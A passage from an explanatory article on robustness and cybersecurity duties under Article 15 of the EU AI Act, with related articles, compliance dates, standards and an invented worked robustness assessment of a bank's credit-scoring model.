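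Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change what a system does by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs technical measures against adversarial examples, false training data, tampered components, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". These measures should prevent and detect attacks and limit the damage. A loan applicant who lies may not be an unauthorised third party, since the bank invited them to fill in the form. But the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a false loan application fits that description.

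Paragraph 4 also covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a bank's model wrongly rejects self-employed people, the bank never finds out that they would have repaid. Retraining the model on approved loans then preserves the mistake. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk in systems that keep learning after they go on the market. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that providers may also have to deal with feedback loops in systems that don't keep learning, because these can lower accuracy too.

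Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and names no attack or perturbation budget. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues explain that the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the provider has to reconsider it regularly. A score that is good enough in 2027 may therefore be too low in 2030.

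### Attacks count as cybersecurity

Researchers treat adversarial robustness as a kind of robustness, but the Act mostly treats it as cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as using "robustness" for failures with unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" for failures caused deliberately. On this reading, a provider could truthfully report that its system meets the Act's robustness requirement after testing it only against unintentional causes of failure, such as typing mistakes and economic downturns.

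The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and its 2020 White Paper on AI both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity, but one passage of the preamble still uses the older meaning of robustness.

The distinction affects what a provider has to do:

- **Level of protection.** A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues take this to mean that the duty is slightly stricter for accidents, perhaps because a provider has more control over them.
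- **Kind of measure.** The Act requires technical and organisational measures against accidents, but mentions only technical ones against attacks. A loan officer's payslip check is an organisational measure, so it is unclear whether a provider has to plan for it. The bank, as deployer, must take both kinds of measure to use the system as instructed.
- **Kind of weakness.** The list of attacks in paragraph 5 applies to "AI-specific" vulnerabilities, which the Act doesn't define. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that fixed, human-written rules replace the AI model. If the weakness disappears, it is AI-specific.

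Under their test, a model that assesses loan forms can have both AI-specific weaknesses and ordinary ones. An overstated income would also fool a written rule that approves anyone who earns over €30,000, so that weakness isn't AI-specific. But if the model has learned to give higher scores to applications sent in the morning, an applicant can exploit this by waiting until morning to apply. The test counts this as AI-specific because no sensible written rule would include the hour. The general duty to resist attacks covers both weaknesses.

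Nolte and colleagues also stress that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. They conclude that a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, a system that satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The preamble limits this to requirements that the provider's declaration of conformity covers. A bank that buys such a system should therefore ask whether the declaration covers false loan applications or only ordinary hacking.

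### The duties around Article 15

Several other articles determine how a provider tests a system and who learns the results.

| Article | What it requires | What it means for a credit-scoring test |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and an acceptable remaining risk | The provider must choose the pass mark before seeing the score |
| 10, data | Suitable, representative data and checks for bias | The test needs enough people from each group |
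| 13, instructions | Information on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The bank learns what the test covered |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Loan officers can see when a score depends on an unchecked entry |
| 86, explanation | An explanation for people whom a decision seriously affects | A rejected applicant learns the main reasons |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a number. The European Commission's *Article 9* page says systems must be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose. It doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the term could naturally be read as a limit on how often the system may fail. The provider also has to consider foreseeable misuse, which surely includes lying on a loan form. Some risk may remain if the provider judges it acceptable, and the provider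 may balance one requirement against another.

Article 10 requires providers to check their data for bias, but a bank can't compare ethnic groups if it doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's amending regulation lets providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. Deployers may do the same under similar conditions, but this provision doesn't require them to look for bias.

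Article 15 requires the instructions to declare a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13, in the copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX, extends this requirement to robustness and cybersecurity. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, a bank must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

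Article 86 gives affected people a direct right to an explanation (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). A rejected applicant can ask the bank what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that this information must enable people to challenge the decision. A list of reasons that changes after a trivial edit to the application form would do little to help them do so.

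### When do these duties apply?

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. According to a Council of the EU document, the rules would have applied after certain end dates even without this confirmation.

The final law has fixed dates instead. The European Union's amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postpones the duties to:

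- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Therefore, as of December 2026, a bank doesn't yet have to meet Article 15.

Some banks may not have to meet it in December 2027 either, because a system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The preamble's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a bank could retrain an old model on new loans without losing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

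The amendment didn't postpone the part of the AI Act that contains the right to an explanation. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual written before the amendment, says the right applies from 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that its applicants have no such right under the Act until then.

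### Who decides whether a system passes?

For most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. According to the amending regulation's preamble, only biometric systems on that list currently involve an outside assessment body. The provider documents its tests and adds the CE mark to declare that the system complies. National authorities can investigate later. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

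Harmonised standards, which a provider can follow to show that it complies, are supposed to make this self-assessment less arbitrary. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline, which was a main reason for the postponement. As late as July 2026, Data Protection Report (2026) wrote that the delay would give the responsible committee time to publish the standards.

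The international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, doesn't fill the gap. Part 1, the general overview that the EU has adopted, describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system could do. Part 2 covers formal methods, the kind of proof described earlier for image classifiers. Part 3 should add tests and metrics, but it was still in development when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025. The series covers only neural networks, but a bank may well use logistic regression or decision trees.

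Tamponi's team doubts that general standards can ever be specific enough. A standard that has to cover surgical robots, exam marking and loans can't say which false entries a bank should test. They propose several layers:

- General standards would define shared terms and principles.
- Standards for each sector would list its main risks and help providers choose suitable tests.
- A public collection of benchmarks and methods, open to proposals from providers, would keep the standards up to date.

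The Commission's request to the standards bodies allows sector-specific standards where appropriate, but according to Tamponi's team, the planned standards were still mostly general.

The United States relies on voluntary guidance. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the standards institute, treats reliability, safety, security and resilience as parts of trustworthy AI. The framework itself imposes no fine on a firm that ignores it. Like Article 15, it doesn't specify how to carry out a robustness audit, so a bank in the US or the EU has to work out the details.

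### A worked assessment of a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank has built its own credit-scoring model and wants to know whether it is ready to use. All the numbers below are invented, and none of the thresholds comes from the Act.

The bank already has a simple backup scorecard. It uses only facts that staff have verified, so false entries on the form don't affect it. Because the Act treats attacks and accidents separately, the bank makes two robustness claims for the new model:

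- When future defaulters change any entry that costs them almost nothing to change, the model still flags at least as large a share of them as the scorecard does, overall and in each group.
- A single typing mistake changes the model's decision on no more than 5% of applications.

The bank then lists what applicants can change.

| Entry | How an applicant could change it | Cost to the applicant | Changes in the main test |
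|---|---|---|---|
| Loan purpose | Choose another menu option | None | All 12 options |
| Hour of application | Wait | None | All 24 hours |
| Income, up to 10% too high | Overstate it | Almost none, because staff accept small differences | 0% to 10%, in steps of 1% |
| Income, more than 10% too high | Forge a payslip | Money and a risk of prosecution | None |
| Credit agency score | Join the account of somebody with a better record | Months of waiting and a willing helper | None |
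| Age | Forge an identity document | Money and a risk of prosecution | None |

The free or nearly free changes give 12 × 24 × 11, or 3,168, versions of each application. The bank can try them all, so its result is exact for these changes, unlike a score from PGD or AutoAttack. The bank counts a defaulter as missed if the system approves any version. Few applicants would find the best version themselves, but one who did could share it online. The bank needs a separate test for forged documents, covering the staff who check them.

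The bank tests the model on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default. It measures the share of defaulters that the model flags and the share of good borrowers that it wrongly rejects. It doesn't use accuracy, because a model that approved everyone would be 90% accurate.

The scorecard flags 70% of the defaulters and wrongly rejects 10% of the good borrowers, so these figures become the thresholds. If the new model did worse than this when applicants cheat, the bank would be safer with the scorecard. The bank sets separate thresholds for employees and self-employed people in the same way. A result passes only if its whole 95% interval is on the right side of the threshold, which is one way to make a threshold "probabilistic".

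Finally, the bank tests the explanations it gives rejected applicants, each of which lists three main reasons. It changes the stated income by up to 1% in either direction, about as much as rounding might, and looks at the cases where the decision stays the same. An explanation is stable if at least two of the three reasons remain in all of these cases. The bank requires this for 90% of the rejections it tests. Unlike the thresholds from the scorecard, this figure and the 5% for typing mistakes are judgements about what applicants should have to accept.

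The results are below, with each threshold in brackets.

| Test | Everyone | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged despite false entries (minimum) | 74% (70%) | 80% (72%) | **50% (62%)** |
| Good borrowers wrongly rejected (maximum) | 9% (10%) | 7% (9%) | **17% (14%)** |
| Decisions changed by a typing mistake (maximum) | 1.8% (5%) | 1.5% (5%) | 3% (5%) |
| Rejections with stable reasons (minimum) | 93.6% (90%) | 97% (90%) | **80% (90%)** |

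The model passes all four tests on average and for employees, but fails three of them for self-employed people. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 50% result is 12 points below the threshold and its margin of error, based on the 200 self-employed defaulters in the test, is about 7 points.

### A single score would have passed this model

If the bank had reported only the 74%, the model would have passed. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden even more. The model's accuracy is 89.9% on honest applications and 89.3% when all the defaulters use false entries, so the bank could truthfully report that attacks lower accuracy by only 0.6 points. Meanwhile, the share of self-employed defaulters the model flags falls from 72% to 50%.

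Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others, and call for research on "robustness hacking", which means choosing a metric because it makes the system look better. Here, accuracy barely changes because defaulters are only a tenth of the borrowers and false entries help only 60 of them.

A checklist might not reveal the problem either. *Article 15*, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. The bank could answer yes even if its system did badly on them.

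### Fixing the model and informing people

To find the cause, the bank changes one entry at a time. False entries let 44 more self-employed defaulters through, and 38 of them need to change only the loan purpose. If staff ask self-employed applicants for proof of the purpose, such as an invoice, the model flags 69% of the defaulters in this group, which is enough to pass.

This doesn't help the 17% of good self-employed borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects, and it doesn't make their explanations more stable. The bank therefore decides to use the scorecard for self-employed applicants until it has a better model. This solution wouldn't suit every group, because using a different model for people of one ethnic group could itself be discriminatory. In that case, the bank would have to improve the model for everyone or not use it.

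The test still has a weakness in that it includes only people who received a loan, because the bank doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The bank could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants to find out, which would also help prevent the feedback loop described above.

The bank's instructions to its loan officers might read:

"Version 4 should be used only for loan applications from employees. In our test, it flagged 80% of the employees who later defaulted, even when they changed the loan purpose and the hour of application and overstated their income by up to 10%. We did not test forged payslips. A yellow warning means the loan purpose needs checking before you approve the loan."

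The warning appears when a different loan purpose would have led to a rejection. It supports human oversight better than a general reminder to be careful, because it shows the officer which entry to check.

A rejected applicant needs a different message:

"Our scoring model rated your application as high-risk, and a loan officer then rejected it. The main reasons were your existing debts, two missed payments last year and the size of the loan. If any of this is wrong, you can send us proof, and a different officer will review the decision."

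This explains the model's role and gives the applicant something to challenge. Before sending these messages, the bank should also check that the listed reasons affect the model's decision, since a stable explanation can still be false.

### Flexible rules or fixed thresholds?

The best argument for flexible rules is that no single number would make sense for every high-risk system. A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes can't be applied to a loan form, and even two banks may face different kinds of fraud. Attackers also change their methods. Nolte and colleagues point out that standards can lag behind the technology, and a threshold that was demanding when lawmakers wrote it could soon be too easy to meet. Providers might also improve only what the official test measures. A fixed minimum for robustness could also force a provider to wrongly reject more honest people, even where attacks are rare.

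The main argument for fixed thresholds is that, under the present rules, the provider picks the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. The bank above could have set a minimum accuracy of 85% under attack and passed easily. An authority that disagreed would have to argue, with no standard to refer to, that 85% wasn't "appropriate". Fixed thresholds would also make systems easier to compare and spare small firms the cost of interpreting vague rules. According to the European Union's amending regulation, countries may apply the rules differently if there are no standards and guidance.

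Lawmakers could set the test method and let the passing threshold vary. A European standard for credit scoring could list the false entries that every bank must test its model against and require results for each group. It could also require a model to do at least as well under attack as a simple scorecard based on verified facts. All banks would follow the same rule, but a bank with a better scorecard would have to meet a higher threshold. The standard would have to define the scorecard so that a bank couldn't lower its threshold by choosing a poor one.
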